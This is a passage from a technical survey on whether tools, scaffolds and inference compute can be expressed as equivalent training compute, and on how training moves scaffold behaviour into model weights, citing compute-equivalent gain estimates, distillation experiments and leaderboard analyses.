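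A curve of a model's performance against inference compute does not settle whether compute is part of the model's capability or one of its affordances, because the measurements are the same either way, as they are with tools. The main limitation of these measurements for safety testing is that, as tokens become cheaper, users can afford larger budgets than any the tester tried. UK AISI is still developing methods to predict scores at those budgets from runs with smaller ones.

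## Expressing tools and inference compute as extra training compute

A developer who wants a higher score can train a bigger model or give the old one more tools and tokens. If a search tool always raised scores by as much as a fivefold increase in training compute, the computation used to make a model, then the model and the tool could both be measured in training compute, and a system's capability would be the total.

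### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, turned this idea into a measure. They wanted to compare improvements made after a model's main training, such as web access, better prompts and agent scaffolds, which researchers had tested on different benchmarks. The compute-equivalent gain of an improvement is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to raise the score by the same amount. The calculation has four steps:

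1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute C, without the improvement.
2. Measure the score of a model trained with the same compute, with the improvement.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the improvement would need to reach the second score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. They searched published results for small improved models that had beaten larger plain ones. Toolformer, for example, is a language model with 6.7 billion parameters (weights) that its developers trained to use a calculator, a search engine, a question-answering system, a translator and a calendar. It took about 1.5 × 10²² floating-point operations (FLOP) to train. On tests of facts, mathematics and dates, it beat GPT-3, which took about 3.1 × 10²³. A plain model would therefore have needed even more compute than GPT-3 to match Toolformer by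 a clear margin, and the gain is at least

3.1 × 10²³ / 1.5 × 10²² ≈ 20

On another set of questions, Toolformer beat a model trained with about 7 times as much compute. It did not improve significantly at translation, even though it had a translation tool, so the gain there was a factor of about 1.

The other estimates vary just as widely:

| Type of improvement | Range of gains | Example with a large gain |
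|---|---|---|
| Tools | About 1 to 43 | Retrieving similar text while predicting Wikipedia articles |
| Prompts | About 2 to over 67 | Step-by-step reasoning on a letter puzzle |
| Scaffolds | Over 10 on a coding test | An agent that searches through possible solutions |
| Choosing among answers | About 6 to over 100 | Generating 1,000 times as many candidate programs |
| Further training on better data | About 1 to over 3,900 | Learning to follow instructions |

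Epoch AI, a research organisation that took part in the study, estimates that the typical gain on relevant benchmarks is equivalent to 5 to 30 times more training compute. These are early figures for models such as GPT-3 and PaLM. They also include more than the effect of affordances, because better data and Toolformer's training with its tools both changed the model's weights.

### When the multiplier is not constant

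If a tool multiplies every model's effective training compute, C, by the same factor g, the score depends only on g × C. Taking the log of this product gives log g + log C, so the tool's and the model's contributions are additively separable, and the tool contributes log g.

But the factor often changes with the size of the model. Davidson and colleagues note that small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use tools, and that step-by-step reasoning usually helps larger models more. This makes the definition ambiguous. Suppose a tool lets a model trained with 10²² FLOP match a plain model trained with 10²³, a factor of 10. If a developer instead wants to match a plain model trained with 10²² FLOP, the tool may reduce the training compute needed by only a factor of 2, because smaller models use it badly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which applies the measure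 to training methods, therefore treats the gain as a function of training compute instead of a fixed number.

A large compute-equivalent gain can also mean that extra training does little to raise scores on the benchmark. Epoch AI found that scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rise by about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training compute above 10²⁴ FLOP. A tool that adds 6 points there is equivalent to using about 3 times as much training compute. If scores on another benchmark rose by only 3 points per tenfold increase, the same 6 points would be equivalent to using 100 times as much.

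When no plain model can do the task, C′ does not exist. Davidson and colleagues gave no estimate for many scaffolds for this reason, including one that let GPT-4 run chemistry experiments through laboratory equipment. A model with no connection to a mail server can't send an email, however much it is trained. Compute-equivalent gain can measure performance, but not this kind of increase in reach.

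### Later estimates

In 2025 Epoch AI applied the measure to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. It fitted a curve of benchmark scores against training compute for OpenAI's GPT models. It used the curve to estimate that GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much training compute to match o1, the first reasoning model, on GPQA Diamond. Across several models and benchmarks, the central estimate was about 10 times as much, with a range from 1 to 100 times. Reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined.

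This gain comes partly from new weights and partly from longer answers. For one pair of Claude models, Epoch AI estimated that the two contributed about equally, but it had to assume that the newer model was the older one with extra reasoning training.

*Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025) measured the gain from letting a model search a store of text. For a Llama 3.1 model, search was worth multiplying training compute by 3.56, and search combined with other methods was worth multiplying it by at least 11. Within a single benchmark, search helped more in science, while reordering the search results helped more in the humanities and social sciences.

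*To Memorize or to Retrieve* (Singh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-controlled experiment on this question. The researchers trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters from scratch, varied how much text each one trained on, and gave each model a searchable store of text. They calculated how many tokens of training each stored token saved. For models trained on fewer than about five tokens per parameter, search was a poor substitute for training. Above that level, each stored token replaced several training tokens.

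This rate could change even if the multiplier were constant, because doubling the effective training of a well-trained model saves more tokens than doubling that of a barely trained one. But the results also depended on the task and the measure. On seven of nine benchmarks, smaller and less trained models improved more in perplexity, which here measures how poorly a model predicts the right answer. When Singh and colleagues scored multiple-choice questions by accuracy instead, larger and more trained models mostly gained more.

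Enlarging the store beyond one token per model parameter added little. In the median case, a store of that size gave 91% of the largest gain, although some stores were 20 times as big. For the larger models, 72% to 92% of the gain remained when the store held only text from their own training. Search therefore helped mainly by retrieving relevant text that the model had already seen in training.

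Forecasters sometimes combine such gains into one figure for "effective compute". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that effective compute from initial training grows more than tenfold a year, and cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that later improvements add a further factor of 3. Multiplying the two assumes that training and later improvements are amounts of the same thing. The data behind the second factor are limited, because nearly all the improvements studied date from 2022 and 2023. Researchers also know little about how improvements combine. If gains multiplied, two tools that were each equivalent to 10 times more training compute would together be equivalent to 100 times more, but Davidson and colleagues suspect that the combined gain is usually much lower. A second search engine, for instance, may mostly find the same facts as the first.

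### Curves of equal performance

Inference compute is easier to compare with training compute because both are amounts of computation. A chart can show the trade-off between them, with training compute on the horizontal axis and inference compute on the vertical axis, both on logarithmic scales. Each point is a system, and each curve joins systems that get the same score. Moving left along a curve means using a model trained with less compute and making up for it with more tokens.

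A straight, sloping line means the exchange rate between training and inference compute is steady. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) describes the simplest case, in which doubling training compute and halving inference compute leaves performance unchanged, so performance depends only on the product of the two, as in a Cobb-Douglas function with equal weights. An L-shaped curve means one can replace the other only near the corner. On the vertical arm, the model has too little training for extra tokens to help, while on the horizontal arm, more training can't make up for too few tokens.

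*Meek Models* attributes its rule to Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson, who studied the trade-off for Epoch AI in 2023. But they offered only a rule of thumb, expecting each technique to cut either training or inference compute by about a factor of 10 while raising the other by somewhat more than a factor of 10. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes their warning that techniques and fields vary too much for a precise general rate. When a program can easily check answers, they thought a developer could cut training compute by a factor of 1,000 by using a million times the inference compute. They drew the trade-off curves as L-shaped, and Epoch AI says the trade usually works over no more than a few factors of 10.

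In a 2026 MIRI fellowship project, Fernando Ruiloba Portilla looked for these curves in public benchmark results. The analysis grouped models by training compute and averaged the ten best scores at each level of token use. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million. By these figures, a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 14 times as many tokens, although the analysis reports an increase of 1.4 orders of magnitude, or about 25 times. Both figures fall within the range of 10 to 100 that the analysis attributes to Villalobos and Atkinson. Inference compute may increase by less than the number of tokens, because models trained with less compute are often smaller and use less computation per token.

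The same analysis compares two OpenAI models released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, the larger of which took about 9 times as much compute to train. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model's score rose about five times as fast with additional tokens as the smaller model's did. On tau2-bench, which tests customer-service agents, the smaller model gained more. The larger model generally had the advantage on harder benchmarks, so extra tokens seem to be a worse substitute for training when tasks are hard. Using a mathematical model, *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) similarly finds that choosing among more answers beats more training if the task is easy and the judge is good, but that this advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

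### Ceilings

If a small model's score levels off below a large model's, no number of tokens can make up the difference. The plateaus in MIRI's analysis seem to be like this, since models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget.

Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, fitted a formula to 106 small models that includes such a limit:

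loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and k the number of attempts at each question. The loss falls as the chance of at least one correct attempt rises, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. The formula is additively separable, so more attempts shrink the last term towards zero but leave the others unchanged. Extra attempts can therefore make up for only a limited shortfall in model size or training. If a larger or better trained model lowers the middle terms by more than G, a smaller or less trained one can't catch up however many attempts it makes.

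This ceiling comes partly from the choice of formula, since even blind guessing eventually succeeds when a perfect checker picks out the right answer. The formula is more believable over the range of attempts that Roberts and colleagues tested than for an unlimited number of attempts.

A scaffold can also exceed what training can achieve. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026), a scaffold raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's score in competition mathematics to a level that a 4-billion-parameter model could match after training on the scaffold's runs. But Gai, Block and Risteski also prove, assuming a widely believed conjecture, that a scaffold can perform some searches that no fixed-depth model can reproduce on every input using only a short chain of reasoning.

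### Whether the curves agree across tasks

For any one task, we can draw curves through the combinations of training compute, inference compute and tools that give equal performance, then number the curves to get a kind of joint quantity. We can infer little about general capability from this quantity unless the same curves hold for other tasks. If a small model with tools and a large model without them are equal in mathematics because they have the same total of a single quantity, they should also be equal in translation and history. The exchange rate between training compute and tools or inference compute could change along the curves, as long as it changed in the same way for every task.

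The evidence is against a single conversion rate for all tasks. Toolformer did better in mathematics than a model with 20 times its training compute, but its tools did not significantly improve its translation. The value of reasoning, search and additional tokens also varied between benchmarks. The plateaus, and tasks that require access to something outside the model, count against expressing affordances as extra training at all. A rate such as 14 or 25 can still be a useful approximation for one benchmark over a limited range.

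To measure AI progress, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes that developers compare models by their perplexity after initial training, and argues that other methods mostly "harness" the intelligence this training produces. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replies that later reinforcement learning does not affect this measure. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that when perplexity stays the same, a broad index of capability still rises about half as fast as the open-weight frontier. Perplexity after initial training therefore misses much of the improvement, though some of what it misses comes from further training and not from affordances.

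Benchmark results support conclusions only about performance on similar tasks. Epoch AI points out that most benchmarks have definite answers that are easy to check, and reasoning models do best on such questions. Davidson and colleagues warn that researchers may choose benchmarks that favour their methods, and some of the comparisons in their own paper involve models that differed in more than training compute. Singh and colleagues avoided the latter problem, but their largest model had only 3 billion parameters. To test the idea properly at the frontier, a developer would have to train several large models that differed only in training compute, then run each with and without the same tools on many kinds of task.

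## Training experiments that move a scaffold into the model

Developers can train a model to behave without a scaffold much as it did with one. They run the model in the scaffold, record what it does, and train it on those records. For example, a scaffold might make an agent reopen every spreadsheet it has saved and check the result. After training, the model may do this without being prompted, in which case the check comes from its weights rather than from the scaffold's software.

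Two kinds of training can move a scaffold into the model. In distillation, a developer collects successful runs made with the scaffold and trains a student model to reproduce their text. In agentic reinforcement learning, the model attempts whole tasks with tools, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the choices in the better-scoring attempts more likely. Distillation requires examples of good behaviour, while reinforcement learning requires only a way to recognise a good result, though the model learns little from a task it never completes.

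### Planning, tool use and memory

*Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "pipeline-based" agents from "model-native" ones. In a pipeline-based agent, hand-written logic determines what happens next and calls the model for parts of the job. In a model-native agent, the model's output determines each action. The survey traces how three abilities moved from the pipeline into the model.

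| Ability | First supplied by software or prompts | Later supplied by training |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | A separate planning program, then prompts to reason step by step | OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning |
| Tool use | Single function calls, then the ReAct loop | OpenAI's o3, which learned when to call tools while reasoning, and Moonshot's K2, which learned from synthetic tool-use runs |
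| Memory | Summaries of old text and searchable stores of past interactions | Longer context windows, and MemAct, in which a model learns when to store and retrieve information |

Reinforcement learning mattered because people seldom record every step of a long job, such as each search, dead end and revision behind a research report. R1 showed that a model could learn to plan from rewards for the final outcome alone.

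Sang and colleagues define a fully model-native agent as one whose behaviour is identical to the model's own policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. This definition fits planning better than tool use or memory, where training has mostly moved the decisions into the model but software still carries them out. o3 may have learned when to search, but a search engine still has to return the results. MemAct still needs software to store the notes, and a longer context window lets a model read more without putting anything into its weights.

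### Removing a specialised scaffold

*Harness-Zero* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, could keep the benefit of a specialised scaffold after the scaffold was removed. Another model built a scaffold for each of three kinds of work: editing spreadsheets, operating simulated apps, and predicting which chemicals would react to make a given product. Each scaffold contained tools, written advice and rules that could change or block an action. For comparison, a plain scaffold gave the model only a shell.

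Runs from the specialised scaffolds made poor training examples because they contained calls to tools that the plain scaffold lacks. The researchers therefore ran the student in the plain scaffold and had a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, review each response before execution, guided by the specialised scaffold. For example, if the student was about to finish without checking its work, the reviewer could substitute a shell command that ran a check. The researchers then trained the student on the corrected runs and removed the reviewer.

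| Task | Untrained, plain scaffold | Untrained, specialised scaffold | Trained, plain scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | 31.0% | 39.0% | 44.0% |
| Apps | 26.8% | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| Chemistry | 12.0% | 38.0% | 30.0% |
| Average | 23.3% | 41.7% | 44.3% |

The chemistry test had 100 tasks, and each system attempted them once. The rise from 12% to 30% is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap between 30% and 38% is only slightly larger than its standard error, and the trained model's leads in the other two rows are also uncertain. Training clearly recovered much of the benefit, but these tests are too small to show whether it recovered all of it.

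Ye and colleagues attribute the shortfall in chemistry to the chemistry scaffold's contents, which included knowledge about reactions and code for generating and checking candidates as well as procedures. The spreadsheet and app scaffolds mainly contained procedures, such as inspecting a file before editing it. One model trained on all three kinds of work averaged 35.8%, below the 44.3% for three separate specialists, though it did slightly better than the spreadsheet specialist on spreadsheets.

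The student might have learned only from GPT-5.6 Sol's skill, not from the scaffold. To check this, the researchers trained other students on different runs of the same 500 chemistry tasks and tested them all in the plain scaffold.

| Training runs | Student's score |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in the plain scaffold | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in the specialised scaffold | 3% |
| Student in the specialised scaffold | 12% |
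| Student, corrected by GPT-5.6 Sol without guidance | 11% |
| Student, corrected by GPT-5.6 Sol with the right answers | 15% |
| Student, corrected by GPT-5.6 Sol with the specialised scaffold as a guide | 30% |

Neither a strong reviewer nor the right answers were enough on their own. The student that scored 3% had learned to call tools that no longer existed, and many of its runs used up all their turns on these calls. Good guidance also requires a good reviewer, since Ye and colleagues found that review by weaker models can do harm.

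They also checked whether the trained model followed the scaffold's procedures. They identified 28 habits that the untrained model showed on certain tasks only with the specialised scaffold. With the plain scaffold, the trained model showed each habit on 82% of those tasks on average. It validated molecules with a chemistry program in all 60 relevant tasks, but it retrieved every page of a long list in only 21 of 53. The trained model also used 27% to 87% fewer input tokens per task, because it no longer had to read the scaffold's long instructions.

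### Temporary advice during reinforcement learning

*SkillScaffold* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses written advice, which it calls "skills", as the temporary aid. The model, Qwen3-8B, first attempts a task four times unaided. After reading those attempts and their outcomes, it writes four pieces of advice. The training software scores each piece by how much including it in the prompt would have raised the probability of the successful attempts and lowered that of the failed ones. If the best piece has a positive score, the model receives it for four more attempts; otherwise it makes those attempts without advice. The software then uses the outcomes of all eight attempts to update the model's weights. In the final tests, the model receives no advice.

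Zhong and colleagues tracked groups of training tasks on which advice had helped the model early on. Later versions of the model, working without advice, succeeded more often on all four benchmarks. The gains ranged from 16.6 points in customer service to 65.0 points in simple science experiments, although the 19.7-point gain in online shopping could be due to chance. These figures probably overstate how much advice the model absorbed, because the researchers had selected tasks on which it needed help, and continued practice would have raised its success anyway. They did not compare the results with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same tasks.

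Results on new tasks give a better estimate. On ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the model scored 94.8% without advice, compared with 85.6% after ordinary reinforcement learning. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the scores were 45.1% and 36.5%. In another version of the experiment, the model learned to write advice but never received any during its attempts. It scored 90.3% on ALFWorld and 41.5% on WebShop. Using the advice therefore seems to have added about 4 points on each benchmark, roughly half of the lead over ordinary reinforcement learning.

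A model can also come to depend on such an aid. Evolving-RL, a rival method, scored 41.8% on WebShop with its skills and 27.7% after the researchers removed them. On ALFWorld, removing them did not lower its score.

### Students that fall short of the scaffold

In the mathematics experiment mentioned earlier, Gai and colleagues give the student model a harder task, which is to write out the scaffold's whole process, including the final answer, in one continuous response. The scaffold organises calls to Qwen3-1.7B as a tree. The calls at the bottom each propose a solution, and each call above them reads several solutions and writes a new one. With four branches at each of three levels, this takes 64 + 16 + 4 + 1 = 85 calls.

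The model solved about 31% of the problems alone and 43.6% with the scaffold, using 85 calls. Students of the same size recovered most of the gain from small trees but levelled off near 36%, while the scaffold's score kept rising as the trees grew. Letting training adjust more of the student's weights added only 2.2 points. A student with 4 billion parameters overtook the scaffold, but it was probably better at mathematics to begin with, so its higher score doesn't prove that it absorbed more of the scaffold.

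For more control, the researchers also trained tiny models from scratch to match brackets and to solve Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes a box onto a target. One scaffold undid steps that a checker scored as unpromising. The other used A*, a standard search method that repeatedly explores the position it estimates to be most promising. When the researchers trained the original model further on the scaffold's runs, it scored about the same as before, and new models trained from scratch on those runs did worse. Training on twenty times as many runs barely helped.

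Larger students did better. On Sokoban, the largest ones outperformed the backtracking scaffold, while the gap with A* shrank from 65 points to 13 but did not close. A simpler scaffold and a longer written chain of reasoning also helped. In a 20-step arithmetic task, a model that had learned to write out at least 19 of the steps did as well alone as in a scaffold.

Size may not explain the whole gap, because one of the scaffolds could use a checker that its student could not. That student lacked the checker's information as well as an organised search.

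### Finding a route through a graph

Gai and colleagues use graph reachability to prove that some scaffolds can do what a student cannot. The problem is to decide whether a driver can get from junction s to junction t on a map of one-way streets. The scaffold keeps a list of the junctions it has reached, starting with s. It queries the model about whether a street leads from a junction on the list to one that is not, and adds any new junction it finds. When it can add no more, it checks whether t is on the list. For 1,000 junctions this takes at most a million queries, each a simple lookup, whereas the student has to answer from the whole map.

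The proof compares three complexity classes, which group problems by the resources needed to solve them as the input grows.

- **AC⁰** contains the problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input. The number of gates may grow only polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the input length. Looking up one street is in AC⁰.
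- **TC⁰** also allows gates that test whether enough of their inputs are on, such as more than half. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, TC⁰ circuits can simulate a transformer, the usual kind of language model, if it has a fixed number of layers and polynomial size.
- **NL** contains the yes-or-no problems that a machine can solve with very little working memory, proportional to the logarithm of the input length, if it may guess and some series of guesses leads to "yes" exactly when that is the right answer. Route-finding is in NL because the machine only has to remember where it is and how many streets it has taken while it guesses the next one.

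Route-finding is also one of the hardest problems in NL. An AC⁰ circuit can convert any other NL problem into a question about a route, so if TC⁰ circuits could solve route-finding, they could solve every problem in NL. Complexity theorists widely believe that they cannot (NL ⊄ TC⁰). If they are right, no student with a fixed number of layers and polynomial size can answer correctly for every map in a single pass.

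A student might do better by writing out some reasoning first. The proof covers this, but only up to c·log₂(n + 1) tokens, where n is the length of the input and c is a fixed whole number. There are few possible chains of that length. With two symbols and c = 1, there are only 2^(log₂(n + 1)) = n + 1, and with a larger fixed vocabulary the number is still polynomial in n. A circuit can check them all at once with two extra layers, so the student remains within TC⁰ and still can't find every route.

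The proof allows very little reasoning. For an input of a million tokens, log₂(n + 1) is about 20, while reasoning models often write thousands of tokens. A transformer with a long enough chain of reasoning can run a graph search itself. The result also concerns maps that grow without limit, and a large enough model could handle every map up to some fixed size. The proof therefore identifies only a possible cause of the students' failures. In the mathematics experiment, the student wrote out the whole tree of attempts, which takes far more text than the proof allows. A small model may just be bad at writing such a long response.

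The results do not contradict *Harness-Zero*, where training recovered much more of the scaffold's benefit. The trained model in *Harness-Zero* still worked in a loop with a shell, so it could take many steps, run code and save results in files, whereas Gai and colleagues removed the loop as well.

### Dependence on the training scaffold

Training can also tie a model's skill to the scaffold it learned in. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), by the KwaiKAT team, describes three ways a coding model can overfit to a single scaffold. It may get used to one format for tool calls and make more errors in another. It may rely on the order in which the scaffold presents earlier steps. It may depend on the scaffold for cues to reflect or stop, and plan badly without them. The team varied all three features of the scaffold during training, but the report gives no measurements of the individual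 problems.

In *Learning What vs. Learning How*, Lee, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) give an example of the first problem. They trained Qwen3-4B on a larger model's successful runs on function-calling tasks, using scaffolds that differed mainly in how the model had to write its calls. Training with the model's native format raised its score in that format from 44.6% to 53.8%. The same training lowered its score from 33.5% to 0.1% when it had to write calls as JSON, a common text format for data. Training on runs in three formats avoided this drop and raised the scores in all three.

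Lee and colleagues distinguish the ability to solve a task from the ability to carry out the solution through a particular scaffold. The model may have kept the first ability. To train only the second, they used "rehearsal", in which the instructions contain the solution and the model only has to execute it. One exercise instructs the model to list the files in a folder and then create a new file named after the first one. The researchers trained some student models on ordinary tasks in other scaffolds, some on rehearsal in the scaffold used for the test, and some on both.

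| Test | Untrained | Tasks in other scaffolds | Rehearsal | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls | 44.6% | 8.5% | 32.5% | 58.8% |
| Medical records | 3.7% | 2.0% | 9.5% | 34.4% |
| Reasoning puzzles | 18.0% | 19.8% | 20.0% | 37.0% |

Rehearsal on the puzzles involved only copying out an answer, so it could teach the model almost nothing about how to solve them. It still made the training from other scaffolds useful. A tester who saw the 8.5% in the first row might have concluded that the model had become worse at the tasks, when much of the problem was that it could no longer use the scaffold properly.

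The two skills can be taught separately, but their effects on the score can't be added together, whatever scale the score is put on. In the function-calling test, training on tasks in other scaffolds lowered the score by 36 points without rehearsal but raised it by 26 points with rehearsal.

Reinforcement learning did less harm than distillation to performance in other scaffolds. When Lee and colleagues used it to train the same model in one medical-records scaffold, the model's score in that scaffold rose by 23.7 points. In the three other scaffolds, one score did not change and the others rose by 0.8 and 7.1 points, so most of the gain was limited to the training scaffold.

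In *OpenForge RL*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026) found somewhat more transfer when they combined distillation with reinforcement learning. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on everyday office tasks, such as reading email and updating support tickets.

| Training | ZeroClaw | OpenClaw | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 11.4% | 12.2% |
| ZeroClaw only | 46.0% | 14.7% | 16.8% |
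| All three scaffolds | 48.5% | 20.9% | 32.5% |

After training only in ZeroClaw, the model gained about a quarter and a third as much in the two unfamiliar scaffolds as it did in ZeroClaw, measured in percentage points, or about half and two thirds as much in log-odds. On either scale, training in Codex itself made a large further difference.

A controlled study by Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026), *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, found much weaker results. They trained Qwen3-8B on recorded runs from four coding scaffolds. One version of the training compared attempts at a task only within the same scaffold. The other compared them across scaffolds, so that if every attempt succeeded in one scaffold and failed in another, the model would learn to imitate the successful ones. The average gains in the four training scaffolds were only 0.48 and 0.77 points, compared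 with a gap of 7.13 points between the best and worst of those scaffolds. Neither version improved significantly in a fifth scaffold.

Training also changed the model's behaviour far less than switching scaffolds did. On Le and colleagues' measure, the mix of searching, editing, testing and other actions differed at least 59 times as much between scaffolds as it did from before to after reinforcement learning. But the model solved only about 6% of the tasks, and nobody trained it in a single scaffold for comparison. The study shows that this training achieved little, which is not strong evidence that a model can't learn to work well in many scaffolds.

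A scaffold that suits a model can also start to hinder it as training continues. In *JoMoHa*, Wu, Lan and colleagues (2026) alternated between training one model to do household tasks in ALFWorld and training another to write the first model's scaffold. The task success rate rose from 83.0% to 90.5%, then fell to 31.5%. To find out why, they tested two versions of the first model, each with and without the same saved scaffold.

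| Version of the model | Without the saved scaffold | With the saved scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 82.5% | 78.5% |
| Later | 48.0% | 31.0% |

With the scaffold, the score fell by 47.5 points, 34.5 because the model itself had become worse and 13 because the model and scaffold fit together less well. In one task, a bug in the scaffold's code made it miss that a sponge was already clean, so it kept inserting instructions to find and clean it. The earlier version of the model finished the task anyway, but the later version reached the limit of 50 turns, although it could do the task in 14 without the scaffold. When Wu and colleagues trained both models together on the outcome of each attempt, the pair reached 97.0%, compared with 89.5% when only the model that did the tasks was trained.

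### What training can and cannot take over

The same procedure can count as an affordance before training and as part of a model's capability afterwards. In 17 of the spreadsheet tasks in *Harness-Zero*, the untrained model reloaded its saved workbook only when it had the specialised scaffold. After training, it did so in all 17 with just a shell.

Training produced a new model with new weights, so the boundary between capability and affordance didn't move for any single model. The procedure, which is an affordance for the old model, is part of the new one. If absolute capability includes whatever a model can do with any scaffold, the check was already one of the old model's absolute capabilities.

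Training may also fail to move the whole procedure into the model. A habit learned in one scaffold can fail in another, as the 0.1% score with JSON showed. Even in the scaffold where it was learned, a habit is less dependable than a rule in software. The specialised scaffold for apps included code to stop the agent from repeating failed calls. The trained model avoided such repetition on 22 of the 31 tasks where the untrained model had needed that code. That may be good enough for a habit that saves time, but it would be a poor substitute for a restriction on dangerous commands, which software can enforce on every call.

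Internet access and live data are harder to train into a model, though training can replace part of what they provide. A model can learn facts that were already online when its developer collected the training data. It may still gain from looking them up, as Singh and colleagues found when they gave models a searchable store of the models' own training text. A model can also estimate things that change slowly, such as a country's population. But because its weights are fixed, a model without live input will give the same range of answers about today's share price whether the price has doubled or halved.

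A model's weights can't give it access to the outside world. A model could memorise a password during training, but the password would do nothing until some software sent it to a server that accepted it. *Harness-Zero* provides a smaller-scale example. Its model learned to validate molecules, but the shell and the chemistry program still ran the checks. Ye and colleagues expect such a model to keep needing at least a minimal scaffold.

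Training can change how much a model gains from access, even though it cannot provide the access itself. For example, a model that has learned when to search and what to look for can do more with an internet connection once an operator provides one.

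## What leaderboard statistics say about model and scaffold

Public leaderboards hold far more runs than any experiment on scaffolds, but nobody planned those runs together. Many combinations of model and scaffold are missing, and the ones people chose to test are not a random sample. Statisticians can still compare models and scaffolds if enough combinations share a model or a scaffold, much as economists compare employers through the workers who move between them.

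The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) runs many of its models in more than one scaffold, so it has more overlap than most leaderboards. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks in programming, web browsing, science and customer service, at a cost of about $40,000. Earlier work had tested four or more of these models in the same scaffold on only two of the nine benchmarks. HAL usually pairs a specialist scaffold, built for one benchmark, with HAL Generalist, in which the model takes every action by writing Python code.

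### A regression on cost and benchmark

Gundlach and colleagues used HAL to compare how much models and scaffolds matter. They first fitted a formula that predicts the log-odds of a system's accuracy from the benchmark it attempted and the logarithm of its cost. The formula's adjusted R², the share of variance it explains after correcting for its number of terms, was 0.519. Adding a term for each scaffold improved the fit more than adding a term for each model.

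The design of the regression probably favours scaffolds. Most specialist scaffolds ran on only one benchmark, so the regression can fit each one's effect to that benchmark. Each model gets a single effect across all benchmarks, which can't capture a difference such as programming well but browsing badly. The regression also accounts for cost before it accounts for models, so if better models tend to cost more, it attributes some of their effect on accuracy to cost. The result therefore concerns accuracy at a given price more than accuracy itself.

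In the strongest cases, switching from the generalist scaffold to a specialist one cut the cost of the same accuracy about 100-fold. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the price of a given level of performance about tenfold a year, so such a switch saves roughly as much as two years of algorithmic progress.

On ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, a scaffold that has the model debug its own programs consistently made models both cheaper to run and more accurate than HAL Generalist did. On GAIA, the specialist scaffold improved some models and hurt others. If that difference in direction is real, the scores can't be split into separate model and scaffold effects on any scale. Some of it may be chance, though, because HAL's version of GAIA has 165 questions, and the difference between two scores can have a standard error of about 5 points.

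Gundlach and colleagues call the analysis a first pass. They measured most effects against one of HAL's few general-purpose scaffolds. If the baseline had been a scaffold without tools, many of the others would have looked far better. A specialist scaffold may also fit its benchmark so closely that it would do worse on similar work elsewhere. Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on CORE-Bench Hard, but the data can't show whether Anthropic achieved this by developing the models and the scaffold together.

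### Other leaderboards

*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports nearly the opposite result from a collection of tasks drawn from many benchmarks. After adjustment for benchmark difficulty, the gap between the best and worst models was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst scaffolds. The comparison included about twice as many models as scaffolds, and a larger sample usually has a wider range, but if the two groups were equally variable, the difference in size would produce a ratio of only about 1.4.

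On the public SWE-bench leaderboard, model and scaffold appear to affect scores by much more similar amounts. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) finds that the same model's scores typically spanned 15.6 points across scaffolds, and the same scaffold's scores typically spanned 12.0 points across models. Scores for the same model and scaffold submitted on different dates typically spanned 5.4 points. One such pair rose from 39.6% to 62.8%, probably because its developers kept changing the scaffold.

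The same analysis fits a simple sum, one number for each model plus one for each scaffold, to 20 combinations that overlap enough to compare. The sum explains 98.9% of the variance, but it uses 16 fitted numbers to describe 20 scores. A sum with that many fitted numbers would explain about 79% of the variance even in random scores, on average. The adjusted R², which corrects for this, is still high at about 0.95, but four spare data points are a weak test of whether models and scaffolds contribute separately or interact. The teams behind the submissions also chose which models to pair with their scaffolds and how hard to tune them.

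### Generalizability theory

Hardy and colleagues ask whether a leaderboard would rank the same models in the same order if the tasks and scaffolds were different. They use generalizability theory, a method that Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book on behavioural measurement. A scaffold affects models' scores the way an examiner affects pupils' essay marks, and a task affects them the way an essay topic does. A strict examiner lowers everyone's marks without changing the order of the pupils. The order changes when an examiner likes one pupil's style, or when one pupil knows a topic unusually well.

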